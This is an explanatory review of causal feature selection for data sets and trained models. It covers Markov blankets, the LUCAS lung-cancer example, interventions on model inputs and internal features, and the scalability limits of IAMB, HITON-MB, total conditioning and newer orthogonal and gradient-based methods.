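# Scalable causal feature selection for explaining high-dimensional machine learning models

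## What is causal feature selection, and whose causes does it look for?

Causal feature selection is a family of methods in statistics and machine learning for finding the few variables in a data set that have a direct causal link to an outcome. It grew out of ordinary feature selection, which looks only for variables that help predict the outcome. A gene-expression data set, for example, can easily have more than 10,000 columns, one for each gene. A researcher who wants to predict a disease from it needs a short list of useful columns, partly to save computing time and partly because a model with too many inputs fits noise. Classical methods choose these columns using correlations. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2019), in their review *Causality-based Feature Selection*, argue for selecting causes instead, because causes explain a prediction better and tend to remain predictive when circumstances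 change.

Researchers have since applied the same ideas to trained models, where the outcome is the model's own output and the candidates are its inputs or internal parts. Both this task and the original one are called causal feature selection, although they can have different right answers for the same data. The survey *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) covers both. It defines the subject by the causal graph around an outcome, and its discussion of interpretability includes methods that set one network input to a chosen value and measure the average change in the network's output.

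### Smoking, lung disease and stained fingers

Suppose that smoking causes lung disease and also stains the fingers, and that lung disease and allergy both cause coughing. A causal graph is a diagram of such facts, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect:

stained fingers ← smoking → lung disease → cough ← allergy

In a causal graph, a variable's parents are its direct causes and its children are its direct effects. *Causality, Machine Learning, and Feature Selection* (Lamsaf, Carrilho and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes causal discovery, which means drawing such a graph from data, from causal inference, which means estimating how large an effect is.

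The example is a cut-down version of LUCAS, an artificial data set about lung cancer. *LUCAS and LUCAP are lung cancer toy datasets* lists the probabilities behind it, with the warning that they "have no biological meaning". Averaged over the variables that the small graph leaves out, 74 per cent of the population has lung cancer. The disease affects 86 per cent of smokers and 33 per cent of non-smokers, 83 per cent of people with stained fingers and 42 per cent of those without, and 89 per cent of people with a cough and 39 per cent of those without. The rate is 74 per cent both for people with an allergy and for those without one. A search for correlated variables therefore returns smoking, stained fingers and cough.

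Once we know whether someone smokes, however, stained fingers don't help predict lung disease. With or without stains, 86 per cent of smokers and 33 per cent of non-smokers have the disease. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Two variables A and B are independent given S if P(A, B | S) = P(A | S) P(B | S), which means that B adds no information about A once S is known. Allergy, by contrast, is unrelated to lung disease by itself but helps predict it among non-smokers who cough. In that group, 74 per cent of those without an allergy have the disease, compared with only 44 per cent of those with one, because an allergy is another possible explanation for the cough.

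Smoking, cough and allergy together thus hold everything these data can offer about lung disease. They form its Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables that makes all others uninformative about a target. In a causal graph without hidden causes, the blanket consists of the target's parents, its children and the children's other parents, which is how allergy gets in. (Some authors, Yu and colleagues among them, use "blanket" for any set with this property and "Markov boundary" for the smallest.)

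Most work called causal feature selection looks for the blanket, because in theory no other set of variables predicts better. Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues (2020), in *Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling*, simulated 100,000 data sets of 25 variables each from random graphs and concluded that the blanket was the optimal set of predictors. But they took the blanket from the graph that generated the data, whereas a researcher with real data has to find it first. With a limited sample, a model may also predict better if it includes some variables from outside the blanket.

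A Markov blanket contains effects as well as causes. The blanket of lung disease includes coughing, for example, but suppressing a cough does not cure the disease. To identify the causes, we have to ask what would happen if someone intervened to set a variable to a chosen value, rather than only observing it. The distribution of Y when an intervention sets X to x is written P(Y | do(X = x)). If nobody smoked, the share of people with the disease would fall from 74 to 33 per cent. Scrubbing everybody's fingers would leave it at 74 per cent, even though it is only 42 per cent among people whose fingers are clean without intervention. Setting a variable cuts the arrows that lead into it, so we cannot tell from scrubbed fingers whether someone smokes.

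In one LUCAS test set, an outside agent manipulates every variable except the disease, so only the direct causes still predict it. In the small graph, smoking is the only predictor left. *LUCAS and LUCAP are lung cancer toy datasets* adds that real experiments rarely allow this much manipulation.

Models based on direct causes also transfer better to new settings. Piccininni and colleagues compare two ways of diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, from a gene variant that helps to cause it (APOE ε4) and from a protein in the spinal fluid that rises as a result of it (tau). A hospital in a region where the variant is more common can keep using the gene-based model as long as the biology is the same. But the meaning of a high protein reading depends on how common the disease is, so the protein-based model may need refitting. Stained fingers have the same weakness, because they stop predicting anything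 once smokers keep their hands clean.

Most causal feature selection uses observational data, because experiments on people are rarely possible. Its algorithms run many conditional independence tests and use the results to infer the causal graph around the target. This inference requires assumptions, usually causal faithfulness and causal sufficiency.

Causal faithfulness means that every independence in the data follows from the structure of the graph rather than from a numerical accident. It fails, for example, when a bell rings whenever two fair coins land differently. Both coins cause the ringing, but each coin alone is statistically unrelated to it, so a method that relies on testing the coins separately will discard both causes.

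Causal sufficiency means that any variable that influences two of the recorded variables is also recorded, so there are no hidden common causes. Deleting the smoking column violates this assumption. Stained fingers then remain related to lung disease whichever other variables we hold fixed, so they enter the Markov blanket, and an algorithm may report them as a cause.

### Causes of a model's output

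Suppose a hospital trains a model on these records to estimate each patient's probability of lung disease. The model may use only stained fingers and cough. As *Supervising Feature Influence* (2018) points out for a similar case, training for predictive accuracy alone does not determine which of several correlated predictors a model will use. The best model limited to stains and cough classifies 81 per cent of patients correctly, only slightly fewer than the 86 per cent for a model with the whole Markov blanket. The two-feature model estimates a probability of 93 per cent for a patient with both signs, 67 per cent for cough alone, 52 per cent for stains alone and 14 per cent for neither.

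| Variable | Correlated with the disease | In the Markov blanket | Direct cause of the disease | Used by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Stained fingers | yes | no | no | yes |
| Cough | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Allergy | no | yes | no | no |

No two columns agree. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define notions like these exactly by specifying when a variable is irrelevant. A variable is marginally irrelevant if it is independent of the outcome, and conditionally irrelevant if it is independent of the outcome given all the other variables. It is causally irrelevant if P(Y | do(X = x)) is the same for every x, so indirect causes count as relevant as well as direct ones. It is functionally irrelevant if the model's output never changes with it, whatever the values of the other inputs. They do not think any one of these is the correct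 definition of importance, but they object to benchmarking methods against each other when the methods are designed to measure different ones.

They also prove when the notions coincide. In a randomised experiment, correlation and causation agree. Given some smoothness, conditional and functional relevance agree when the outcome is an exact function of the variables and no variable is redundant given the rest. A model that computes its output without random steps automatically meets the exactness condition. The no-redundancy condition is harder to meet, because neighbouring pixels, or columns such as smoking and stained fingers, largely duplicate each other.

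So statistics can mislead about a model much as they do about the world. The hospital's model ignores the smoking column, yet its average output is 82 per cent for smokers and 47 per cent for non-smokers. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) traces a dispute about SHAP, a popular method for dividing a prediction among its inputs, to this confusion between observing a value and setting it. The paper's example is a model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, with data in which the two inputs are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and are always equal. Averaging over the cases in which x₂ was observed to have its value gives the irrelevant x₂ a credit of x₁/2 − 1/4, which is never zero. The credit is correctly zero if one sets x₂ and lets x₁ vary as it usually does.

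Janzing and colleagues give the general rule E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)], where f is the model, Y is its output, and T is the set of inputs under study. The right-hand side is the model's average output when the inputs in T are fixed at x_T and the remaining inputs are drawn from their ordinary joint distribution. The formula does not involve the causal graph among the inputs. They derive it by distinguishing the patient's properties from the numbers entered into the program. Those numbers cause the output, and no other causal knowledge is necessary.

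This gives research on models an advantage over epidemiology. Anyone with access to a model can run it on any inputs, changing one entry at a time, as often as the budget allows. Hidden common causes are no obstacle, since anything that affects the output must do so through entries the experimenter controls. An explanation can then describe how the output would have differed under other conditions, which is the form that *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) favours.

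However, breaking the correlations between inputs means giving the model combinations that rarely occur in the training data, such as a heavy smoker with unstained fingers. Training for accuracy barely constrains how the model behaves on them, so an experiment can correctly measure its responses to these inputs and still reveal little about how it will behave on the patients it will be used for.

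### Why a right answer can be the wrong one

Suppose a patient with a cough and stained fingers asks what to do about a model's output of 93 per cent. Telling the patient that scrubbing off the stains would lower it to 67 per cent is correct about the model but useless as medical advice. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) makes the general point that variables which do not cause the target can still cause the prediction. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) give the example of a hospital that screens visitors for Covid with a model that takes symptoms into account. Cough drops change the predicted diagnosis but not the infection. The three authors call a change in the decision "acceptance" and a change in the real state "improvement", and argue that advice to the people affected should aim at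 improvement.

Lenders face the same problem. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) gives the example of applicants who open dummy credit card accounts to raise their score, which does not make them more able to repay. If enough people follow such advice, the model becomes less accurate, the lender retrains it, and the advice no longer even raises their scores.

The opposite mistake is to answer a question about the model with facts about the world. An auditor who wants to know why the hospital's model flagged a patient learns nothing from the answer "smoking", because editing that entry leaves the output unchanged. Sometimes the fault is a mismatch between the model and the world. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a model of pneumonia risk that predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma than for patients without it. A hospital that used it to decide on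 admissions might deny asthmatic patients care they need. Even an accurate list of the causes of pneumonia would not have exposed this fault. Exposing it required examining how the model responded to the asthma entry. The researchers, whose team included a physician, then edited the model to predict an average risk.

### Looking inside, and the size of the search

Researchers can also run experiments of this kind on the internal parts of a neural network, which is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on. A part's activations are the numbers it produces on a given input, and a researcher can overwrite them during a run as easily as they can change an input. A component is any part whose activations can be recorded and altered in this way, from a single neuron to a whole layer block. Transformers,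 the networks behind current language models, keep one list of numbers for each token (a word or a piece of one). Their attention heads are components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, while other blocks process each token's list separately.

After the words "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, should continue with "Mary". Earlier research credits certain attention heads with supplying the right name and others with suppressing "John". In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran 300 such sentences to study what happens inside the model when it picks the wrong name. They looked at learned features, which a separately trained sparse autoencoder extracts from the model's activations. One feature, labelled "cryptographic keys", was on average about 56 times as active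 in the failures as in the successes. It responded to the 45 sentences in which John hands over "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of them.

Removing this feature did not fix the failures, although it had looked like their cause. When the researchers subtracted its contribution from the activations, accuracy on the 45 sentences fell from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent. The word "keys" seems to have led to both the feature's activation and the failures, roughly as smoking causes both stained fingers and lung disease. Other features could still be causes, because the researchers removed only the one that tracked failure most closely, and nine more tracked it almost as well.

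Each candidate of this kind needs its own check, and the number of candidates varies enormously between fields. Many tabular studies have a few dozen columns, and LUCAS has 11 besides its target. Cancer genomics datasets can have tens of thousands, and Yu, Liu and Li (2018), in *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection*, cite a web page dataset for spam detection with about 16 million features. The internal features of a language model can also be very numerous. GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, with 124 million parameters, but its standard set of sparse autoencoders has 24,576 learned features at each of 12 points in the network, about 295,000 in all. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes dictionaries of the same size for the attention outputs and the other blocks as well, for a total of nearly 1.2 million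 units before pruning.

The two searches differ in how easily researchers can get more data. Someone studying a model can always run it again, but a geneticist with 20,000 variables and a few hundred patients cannot make up for the shortage by running more independence tests, because every test relies on the same patients.

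## Why do methods that learn causes from data break down with many variables?

A geneticist looking for the Markov blanket of a disease among 20,000 genes cannot check every set of genes, since even 50 variables have about 10¹⁵ subsets. Algorithms therefore build the blanket step by step, using conditional independence tests to decide which variables belong in it. They work well on the five variables of the smoking example, but with thousands of variables there are too many tests to run, each test needs more data than is available, errors accumulate, and the assumptions behind the tests fail more often.

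### How the search works

The usual design is a grow-and-shrink search. Its measure of dependence is conditional mutual information,

I(X; Y | S) = Σ P(x, y, s) log [P(x, y | s) / (P(x | s) P(y | s))],

where Y is the target, X is a candidate and S is the set of variables we hold fixed. This is the amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows S. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given S.

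One widely used algorithm of this kind is IAMB (Incremental Association Markov Blanket), which dates from 2003. In *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection*, Yu and colleagues describe its steps:

1. Start with S empty.
2. Grow: compute I(X; Y | S) for every candidate outside S. Add the candidate with the highest value, provided that a test finds it dependent on Y given S. Repeat until no candidate passes.
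3. Shrink: test each member of S again, holding all the other members fixed, and remove it if it is independent of Y.

In the smoking example, cough starts with the highest value (0.19 bits), followed by smoking (0.18), stained fingers (0.10) and allergy (zero). IAMB adds cough to S, after which smoking has the highest value (0.13) and allergy has risen from zero to 0.04. IAMB adds smoking next, which reduces the value for stained fingers to zero, and then adds allergy. The result is the correct blanket, and the shrink phase removes nothing.

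The shrink phase matters when a variable enters before the one that makes it redundant. This happens easily in Grow-Shrink, an older algorithm that goes through the candidates in a fixed order and adds the first one that passes the test (Mielniczuk, 2022, *Information Theoretic Methods for Variable Selection*). If stained fingers come first in the order, they enter immediately. Smoking, cough and allergy follow, and the shrink phase then removes stained fingers, which are independent of the disease given the other three.

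HITON-MB, also from 2003, first looks only for the target's parents and children. These remain related to the target whatever else we hold fixed, so a single set that makes a candidate independent of the target is enough to rule it out. HITON-MB adds candidates in order of their association with the target. After each addition, it tests the selected variables against subsets of the others and permanently discards any that one of these subsets makes independent of the target. In the example, it keeps cough and smoking and drops stained fingers. It also rejects allergy, which is unrelated to the disease by itself, so a second stage repeats the search around cough and around smoking. The search around cough finds allergy, which becomes related to the disease once we hold cough fixed. This pattern identifies allergy as another parent of cough.

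Some false members survive the first stage. Suppose cough and allergy both also cause a sore throat. A sore throat is then related to lung disease through cough. Holding cough fixed does not remove the relation, because a patient who coughs without a sore throat is less likely to have an allergy and so more likely to have the disease. Removing it requires holding cough and allergy fixed together, but HITON-MB has already discarded allergy. It corrects the mistake by also searching for the parents and children of sore throat. If sore throat were a parent or child of the disease, this search would have to return the disease. The search takes allergy into account and rejects the disease.

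Total conditioning tests each candidate variable once instead of searching step by step. One test is enough because, under causal faithfulness, a variable belongs to the blanket exactly when it is related to the target given all the other variables. The smoking example takes four tests, each with the other three candidates held fixed, and only stained fingers turn out to be unrelated to the target.

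| Algorithm | What each test holds fixed | Number of tests for n candidates, with at most k selected at once |
|---|---|---|
| IAMB | everything selected so far | about n × k, at worst n² |
| HITON-MB | subsets of what it has selected so far | up to 2ᵏ for each check of a variable, with further searches around each parent and child |
| Total conditioning | all other variables | n |

### The number of tests

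Without such shortcuts, a search has to consider every set of variables that might separate a candidate from the target. With 50 variables to choose from and at most three in a set, there are 20,876 possible sets for one candidate and one target: the empty set, 50 single variables, 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. With 1,000 variables, there are about 167 million.

IAMB and HITON-MB avoid most of this work because they hold fixed only variables they have already selected. For 20,000 genes and a blanket of ten, IAMB needs roughly 200,000 tests, which is manageable. HITON-MB is more sensitive to the number of selected variables because it tests subsets of them, and ten variables have 1,024 subsets while 30 have more than a billion. Users therefore limit subset size. A limit of three leaves 176 subsets of ten variables, but some false members can be detected only with larger subsets, so the resulting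 blanket is approximate.

*Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (Garcez Vicente, van Seeventer and Salehkaleybar, 2026) compared these three algorithms and Fast-IAMB, a variant of IAMB that can add several candidates per round, on simulated data from random graphs of 8 to 250 variables. With 15,000 samples, HITON-MB ran considerably more tests than the other three, which needed similar numbers. Running times were comparable up to 50 variables, but on larger graphs total conditioning became much slower than the rest because each of its tests involves nearly every variable.

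Garcez Vicente and colleagues found that the choice of algorithm made little difference to the accuracy of their causal effect estimates. They chose total conditioning for graphs of up to 50 variables and Fast-IAMB for larger ones. Their smallest samples had 1,000 observations for at most 250 variables, so the comparison provides little evidence about genetics, where variables outnumber observations.

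### The data each test needs

To test whether stained fingers and lung disease are independent given smoking, cough and allergy, an analyst sorts the patients into eight groups, one for each combination of the three variables held fixed, and looks for an association within the groups. Yu and colleagues give a common rule for the number of samples N that such a test needs:

N > 5 × r_X × r_Y × r_S

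Here r_X and r_Y are the numbers of values that the two tested variables can take, and r_S is the number of groups. The test of stained fingers thus needs more than 5 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 160 patients. Each additional yes-or-no variable held fixed doubles this number, so holding ten fixed creates 1,024 groups and requires more than 20,480 patients. Total conditioning needs this many on the full LUCAS data set, because testing one of the 11 columns means holding the other ten fixed. A study with 300 patients can hold only three yes-or-no variables fixed.

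IAMB tests each candidate variable within groups of samples that share the same values for every variable selected so far, so the data it needs grow exponentially with the size of the Markov blanket. HITON-MB usually needs less data because holding a small subset of the selected variables fixed is often enough to rule out a false candidate. When the groups are too small, tests tend to miss real dependence. Mielniczuk describes this failure on data from a feature selection competition, where greedy selection by conditional mutual information stopped detecting relevant variables very early.

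Variables with many possible values cause the same problem even when there are few variables. Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski (2026), in *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption*, drew 5,000 samples from each of four benchmark networks, all with fewer than 50 variables, and searched for the Markov blankets of the ten best-connected variables in each. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of reported members that are real with the share of real members that the algorithm reports, and has a maximum of 1. HITON-MB scored 0.76 on the Alarm network but only 0.34 on Barley, whose variables have many more possible values. It took less than four seconds on each network, so computing time was not the obstacle.

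Continuous data allow a more economical test if the relations are linear and the variables follow a normal distribution. The analyst predicts X and Y from the variables in S by linear regression and correlates what the two regressions leave unexplained. The result is the partial correlation r, which enters the Fisher z statistic:

z = √(N − |S| − 3) × ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

Here |S| is the number of variables held fixed. If X and Y are independent given S, z approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value above 2.58 or below −2.58 counts as dependence at the 1 per cent level. With 1,000 samples and a partial correlation of 0.1, z is 3.2 when S has three variables, 2.2 when it has 500 and 1.0 when it has 900. The test therefore detects the same association only in the first case.

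The number of samples now only has to grow in proportion to the number of variables, which is why Garcez Vicente and colleagues could run total conditioning on their simulated data. But the formula requires N to be greater than |S| + 3. With 20,000 genes and 300 patients, total conditioning would have to predict the disease from 19,999 genes. A regression with at least as many adjustable coefficients as patients can fit every patient exactly. It then leaves no unexplained variation to correlate, whatever the true relation between the remaining gene and the disease. Methods designed for such data have to restrict the regression through further assumptions.

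### How errors accumulate

A test at the 1 per cent level wrongly selects about one in every 100 irrelevant variables. Testing 10,000 irrelevant variables once each therefore produces about 100 false selections. Even if the tests also find ten true members of the blanket, about 91 per cent of the selected variables are irrelevant.

IAMB adds only the strongest candidate in each round, so it does not add all of these at once. But in a sample of 300, the strongest of 10,000 chance correlations is typically above 0.2, so IAMB would add that variable before a real cause with a correlation of 0.15.

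A stricter threshold reduces false selections but misses more real causes. Dividing the 1 per cent level by the 10,000 candidates keeps the chance of any false selection in the first round below about 1 per cent. But with 300 samples, a correlation must then exceed 0.28 to count, so the test will almost certainly miss the real cause with a correlation of 0.15. Later rounds are harder to analyse because the search uses the same data to choose S and to run the next test. Mielniczuk notes that no formal results establish how likely a practical grow-and-shrink search is to recover the blanket. Stopping rules that correct for repeated testing have given promising results, but they lack guarantees for the same reason.

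An early mistake also makes later ones more likely. If the search misses cough, it will miss allergy too, since allergy is informative only when we hold cough fixed. If it adds an irrelevant yes-or-no variable, every later IAMB test divides the patients into twice as many groups.

HITON-MB also removes a variable for good after one mistaken finding of independence. Suppose a true cause has to pass 176 tests and has a 1 per cent chance of failing each. If the failures were unrelated, HITON-MB would keep it only 17 per cent of the time. The actual rate is higher because the tests use the same patients and their failures overlap, but each extra test is still another chance to lose a true cause.

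### Assumptions that rarely hold in large graphs

More data would reduce these errors if the algorithms' assumptions held. Exact violations of one assumption, causal faithfulness, require a numerical coincidence, but near-violations also matter because an algorithm cannot distinguish a very weak dependence from none in a finite sample.

Suppose that exercise reduces weight directly but also increases appetite, which increases weight. In a linear model where the random variation in each variable has a variance of 1, the covariance of exercise and weight is a + bc, where a is the direct effect, b is the effect of exercise on appetite and c is the effect of appetite on weight. If a = −0.29, b = 0.5 and c = 0.6, the two effects nearly cancel and the covariance is only 0.01. An analyst then needs about 90,000 samples for an even chance of detecting the association at the 1 per cent significance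 level. With fewer samples, HITON-MB will probably discard exercise at the start. IAMB can still find exercise after adding appetite, because holding appetite fixed reveals the direct effect.

Strong causal faithfulness rules out such cases by requiring that every partial correlation exceed some threshold λ in absolute value, unless the causal graph forces it to be zero. For the PC algorithm, which reconstructs an entire sparse graph from independence tests, λ has to be of the order of √(d log p / N), where p is the number of variables, d is the largest number of links that any variable has, and N is the number of samples. With 20,000 variables, 300 samples and at most five links per variable, λ is about 0.4, ignoring a constant factor.

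Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, calculated how often linear models meet this condition when the strength of each arrow is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. A large share of models violate it even with ten variables, two neighbours per variable on average and a λ of only 0.01. The share grows with the number of variables and the density of the graph, because there are more partial correlations that may be close to zero. The share may differ in practice, since real effects need not be spread evenly between −1 and 1. The result also gives more reason to doubt methods that reconstruct whole graphs, such as PC, than searches for a single target's Markov blanket, which depend on fewer of these correlations.

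Some relations are hard to detect because several causes act jointly. Lee and colleagues simulated an outcome that is usually 1 when exactly one of three coins shows heads. Each coin is related to the outcome, which is 1 in 30 per cent of cases when that coin shows heads and 50 per cent when it shows tails. Grow-Shrink found all of the blanket members with 1,000 samples but only 28 per cent of them with 100. If the outcome depends instead on whether the number of heads is odd, no single coin or pair of coins gives any information about it.

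An algorithm can find such causes by testing candidates in groups, but the number of groups grows quickly with their size, and larger groups need more data to test. Lee and colleagues' algorithm recovered the odd-number relation when it tested groups of three. On the Barley network, however, going from pairs to groups of three raised its running time from 58 to 336 seconds and lowered its score from 0.52 to 0.31. The score fell because the larger tests had too few samples.

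Hidden common causes change which variables are in the blanket. When the smoking column is missing, stained fingers enter the blanket. If some people stain their fingers with dye at work, occupation enters too, because it helps to tell whether a stain is due to smoking. A hidden cause can thus add a group of variables that neither cause the disease nor result from it. Recording more variables makes a hidden cause less likely, but it also adds candidates and tests.

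The way researchers collect samples can also create false links, a problem called selection bias. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias*, give the example of cells that researchers grow for several generations before measuring their genes. Fast-growing cells come to dominate the culture, so if genes A and B both affect growth, they become statistically related among the surviving cells even if neither affects the other. Standard measurements of gene expression also miss some of the proteins that regulate several genes, so some common causes are missing from the data. Li and colleagues point out that most algorithms for finding a Markov blanket assume that neither problem is present.

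Even when all these assumptions hold, an algorithm needs a reliable independence test. For continuous variables, Shah and Peters proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) that no test works for every distribution. In Mielniczuk's summary, a test that raises false alarms at most 1 per cent of the time for every conditionally independent distribution in a broad natural class also detects any given dependence at most 1 per cent of the time. Ignoring the data and declaring dependence at random in 1 per cent of cases would work as well.

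X and Y may both depend on S in an arbitrarily complicated way, so a finite sample cannot distinguish a direct relation between X and Y from one that runs entirely through fine details of S. Every useful test therefore has to assume something about these relations. The Fisher z test assumes that they are linear and that the variables are normally distributed. Dividing continuous variables into bands makes the group-based test possible, but patients within a band still differ, and those differences can make X and Y look related when they are independent given S. Such assumptions become harder to check as S grows, because the data cover a smaller fraction of the possible combinations of values.

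### Several equally good blankets

Large data sets often contain variables that are nearly copies of one another, such as genes that switch on together. Suppose the hospital's records include two identical columns, "smokes" and "buys cigarettes". Either column, together with cough and allergy, contains all the available information about lung disease. There are then two smallest sets of variables that contain this information, and no way to choose between them from the data. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. It also violates causal faithfulness, because once either column is known, the other is independent of the disease, even if only smoking is a cause.

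When two columns are duplicates, such as "smokes" and "buys cigarettes", IAMB selects one, depending on how it breaks ties, and then rejects the other as redundant. Total conditioning instead tests each column while holding the other fixed, so it finds both irrelevant and returns a Markov blanket that contains neither.

If two nearly identical columns differ for 1 per cent of patients, the Markov blanket may be unique in theory, but a study of 300 patients has only about three who can help identify which column matters. A slightly different sample could easily reverse the choice. If ten members of a blanket each have one near-copy, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets predict almost equally well, and when an algorithm reports only one of them, readers can't tell from its output that the others exist.

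## Which statistical methods scale further, and do their selections hold up?

Some newer methods for finding a Markov blanket mainly save computing time. They discard candidates early, replace the search over subsets with one regression comparison per variable, or train a single model to handle every query. Others weaken the causal faithfulness assumption so that they miss fewer true members of the blanket, but this takes more computing time.

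### Dropping candidates early

IAMB retests every remaining candidate in each round, although most of 20,000 genes may show no relation to the disease in the first round. *Forward-Backward Selection with Early Dropping* (Borboudakis and Tsamardinos, 2019) drops a candidate for the rest of the pass as soon as it tests independent of the target given the variables selected so far. If 1,000 genes remain after the first round, each later round tests at most 1,000. Finding a blanket of ten then takes about 30,000 tests instead of 200,000.

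One pass is not enough. In the smoking example, the first pass drops allergy. A second pass starts from cough and smoking, reconsiders all the other variables and adds allergy.

Two passes are enough if causal faithfulness and causal sufficiency hold and the test results are all correct. The first pass keeps all the target's parents and children, and the second adds the children's other parents. If there are hidden common causes, the search may have to repeat until it finds no new variables to add. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos found that early dropping made forward-backward selection roughly 10 to 100 times faster without hurting predictive performance.

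Tsamardinos, Borboudakis and colleagues (2019), in *A Greedy Feature Selection Algorithm for Big Data of High Dimensionality*, spread the same search over many processors. Each processor tests the candidates on its own block of rows and columns. The algorithm combines the p-values from different blocks of rows, much as a meta-analysis combines clinical trials, and stops testing a candidate once it clearly won't be selected in that round. Running time grew in proportion to the number of variables, and one application used simulated genetic data with 500,000 samples.

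Splitting the data into blocks works only for datasets with many rows, because each block needs enough rows for its own tests. A genetics study with 300 patients is too small to split.

### One regression comparison per variable

Total conditioning also tests each variable once, but it breaks down when variables outnumber samples. Soleymani, Raj and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Feature Selection via Orthogonal Search*, keep the idea of one test per variable and make it tolerant of imperfect regressions. They assume that the outcome is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise:

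Y = θ₁X₁ + … + θₚXₚ + U

Here θⱼ is the direct effect of Xⱼ, and the noise U averages zero whatever values the candidates take. The candidates themselves may be related to one another in complicated ways. Write X₋ⱼ for all candidates except Xⱼ. The best prediction of Y from X₋ⱼ is

E[Y | X₋ⱼ] = θⱼ E[Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ] + Σₖ≠ⱼ θₖXₖ

Subtracting this from the first equation removes every other candidate:

Y − E[Y | X₋ⱼ] = θⱼ (Xⱼ − E[Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ]) + U

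The left side is a residual, the part of Y that the other candidates fail to predict. The bracket on the right is the corresponding residual of Xⱼ. Multiplying both sides by the residual of Xⱼ and averaging gives the score:

scoreⱼ = E[(Y − E[Y | X₋ⱼ]) (Xⱼ − E[Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ])] = θⱼ E[(Xⱼ − E[Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ])²]

The noise term vanishes, so the score is zero exactly when Xⱼ has no direct effect, unless the other variables completely determine Xⱼ. For example, if "smokes" and "buys cigarettes" were duplicate columns, both would score zero, as they do under total conditioning.

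Multiplying the residuals also makes the score less sensitive to errors in the regressions. Suppose the prediction of Y is off by a and the prediction of Xⱼ is off by b, where both errors depend only on X₋ⱼ. Each true residual averages zero for any given X₋ⱼ, so the terms that contain only one error average to zero and the score changes by E[ab]. If both errors are typically a tenth of a standard deviation, the score changes by at most a hundredth of the product of the two standard deviations. "Orthogonal" refers to this reduced sensitivity. An analyst can therefore use flexible or penalised regressions, usually fitting them on one part of the data and computing the score on the rest.

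A penalised regression such as the lasso, which sets most coefficients to zero, can handle more variables than samples, provided that only a few of the variables matter. The typical error of a lasso regression is of the order of √(s log p / N) standard deviations of the noise, where s is the number of relevant variables. For ten relevant genes among 20,000, that is about 0.57 with 300 patients and 0.06 with 30,000. The product of two such errors is about 0.33 in the small study, which could easily hide or imitate an effect, and 0.003 in the large one.

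The number of regressions grows only in proportion to the number of variables, although each regression also gets larger. A study of 20,000 genes needs 40,000 regressions, which can all run in parallel.

Orthogonal search can miss a cause whose effect is not linear. If Y = X² + U and X follows a standard normal distribution, positive and negative values of X raise Y equally, and the average product of the residuals is zero. Quinzan, Soleymani and colleagues (2023), in *DRCFS*, instead measure how much the best prediction of Y changes when we leave Xⱼ out:

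χⱼ = E[(E[Y | X] − E[Y | X₋ⱼ])²] = E[E[Y | X]²] − E[E[Y | X₋ⱼ]²]

In the example, χ is 2, so DRCFS can find the cause. It needs one regression on all the variables and, for each variable, another with that variable left out. The outcome may now be any function of its causes plus independent noise.

The name stands for doubly robust causal feature selection. To estimate E[E[Y | X]²], one can fit two separate approximations, g and a, to the function E[Y | X] and average Y·g(X) + a(X)·(Y − g(X)). The bias of this average is minus the average product of the two approximations' errors, so it is zero if either approximation is right and small if both are nearly right. Without the second term, the bias would be proportional to the error in g.

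Both methods fail if the outcome causes one of the candidates. Among patients who are alike in smoking, stains and allergy, those who cough are more likely to have the disease, so the noise U no longer averages zero for every value of cough. In the smoking example, the orthogonal scores are:

| Candidate | Score with cough among the candidates | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cough | 0.077 | – |
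| Smoking | 0.030 | 0.043 |
| Allergy | −0.027 | 0 |
| Stained fingers | 0 | 0 |

With cough included, the method returns the whole Markov blanket and ranks an effect of the disease above its cause. It correctly returns smoking alone when we exclude cough, which we can do only because we already know that coughing comes after the disease. Measurement dates often show this order, but a tissue sample from a patient who is already ill does not show which gene activity preceded the disease. Hidden common causes of the outcome and a candidate violate the assumption about U in the same way. Neither problem arises when the outcome is a trained model's output.

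### Replacing the tests with a trained model

*Gradient-based Causal Feature Selection* (2025) turns the search into an optimisation problem. A neural network learns to reconstruct the variables from one another, and its weights yield a matrix A whose entries give the strength of each possible arrow. Training penalises reconstruction errors and superfluous arrows, under the condition that the arrows form no loops:

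tr(exp(A ∘ A)) = d

Here d is the number of variables, A ∘ A squares each entry of A, exp is the matrix exponential and tr sums the diagonal. The exponential sums the strengths of all paths through the graph, and its diagonal contains the sums for paths that return to their starting point. The trace therefore exceeds d whenever the graph has a loop. Because this condition is smooth, training can adjust all the arrows gradually instead of testing graphs one at a time.

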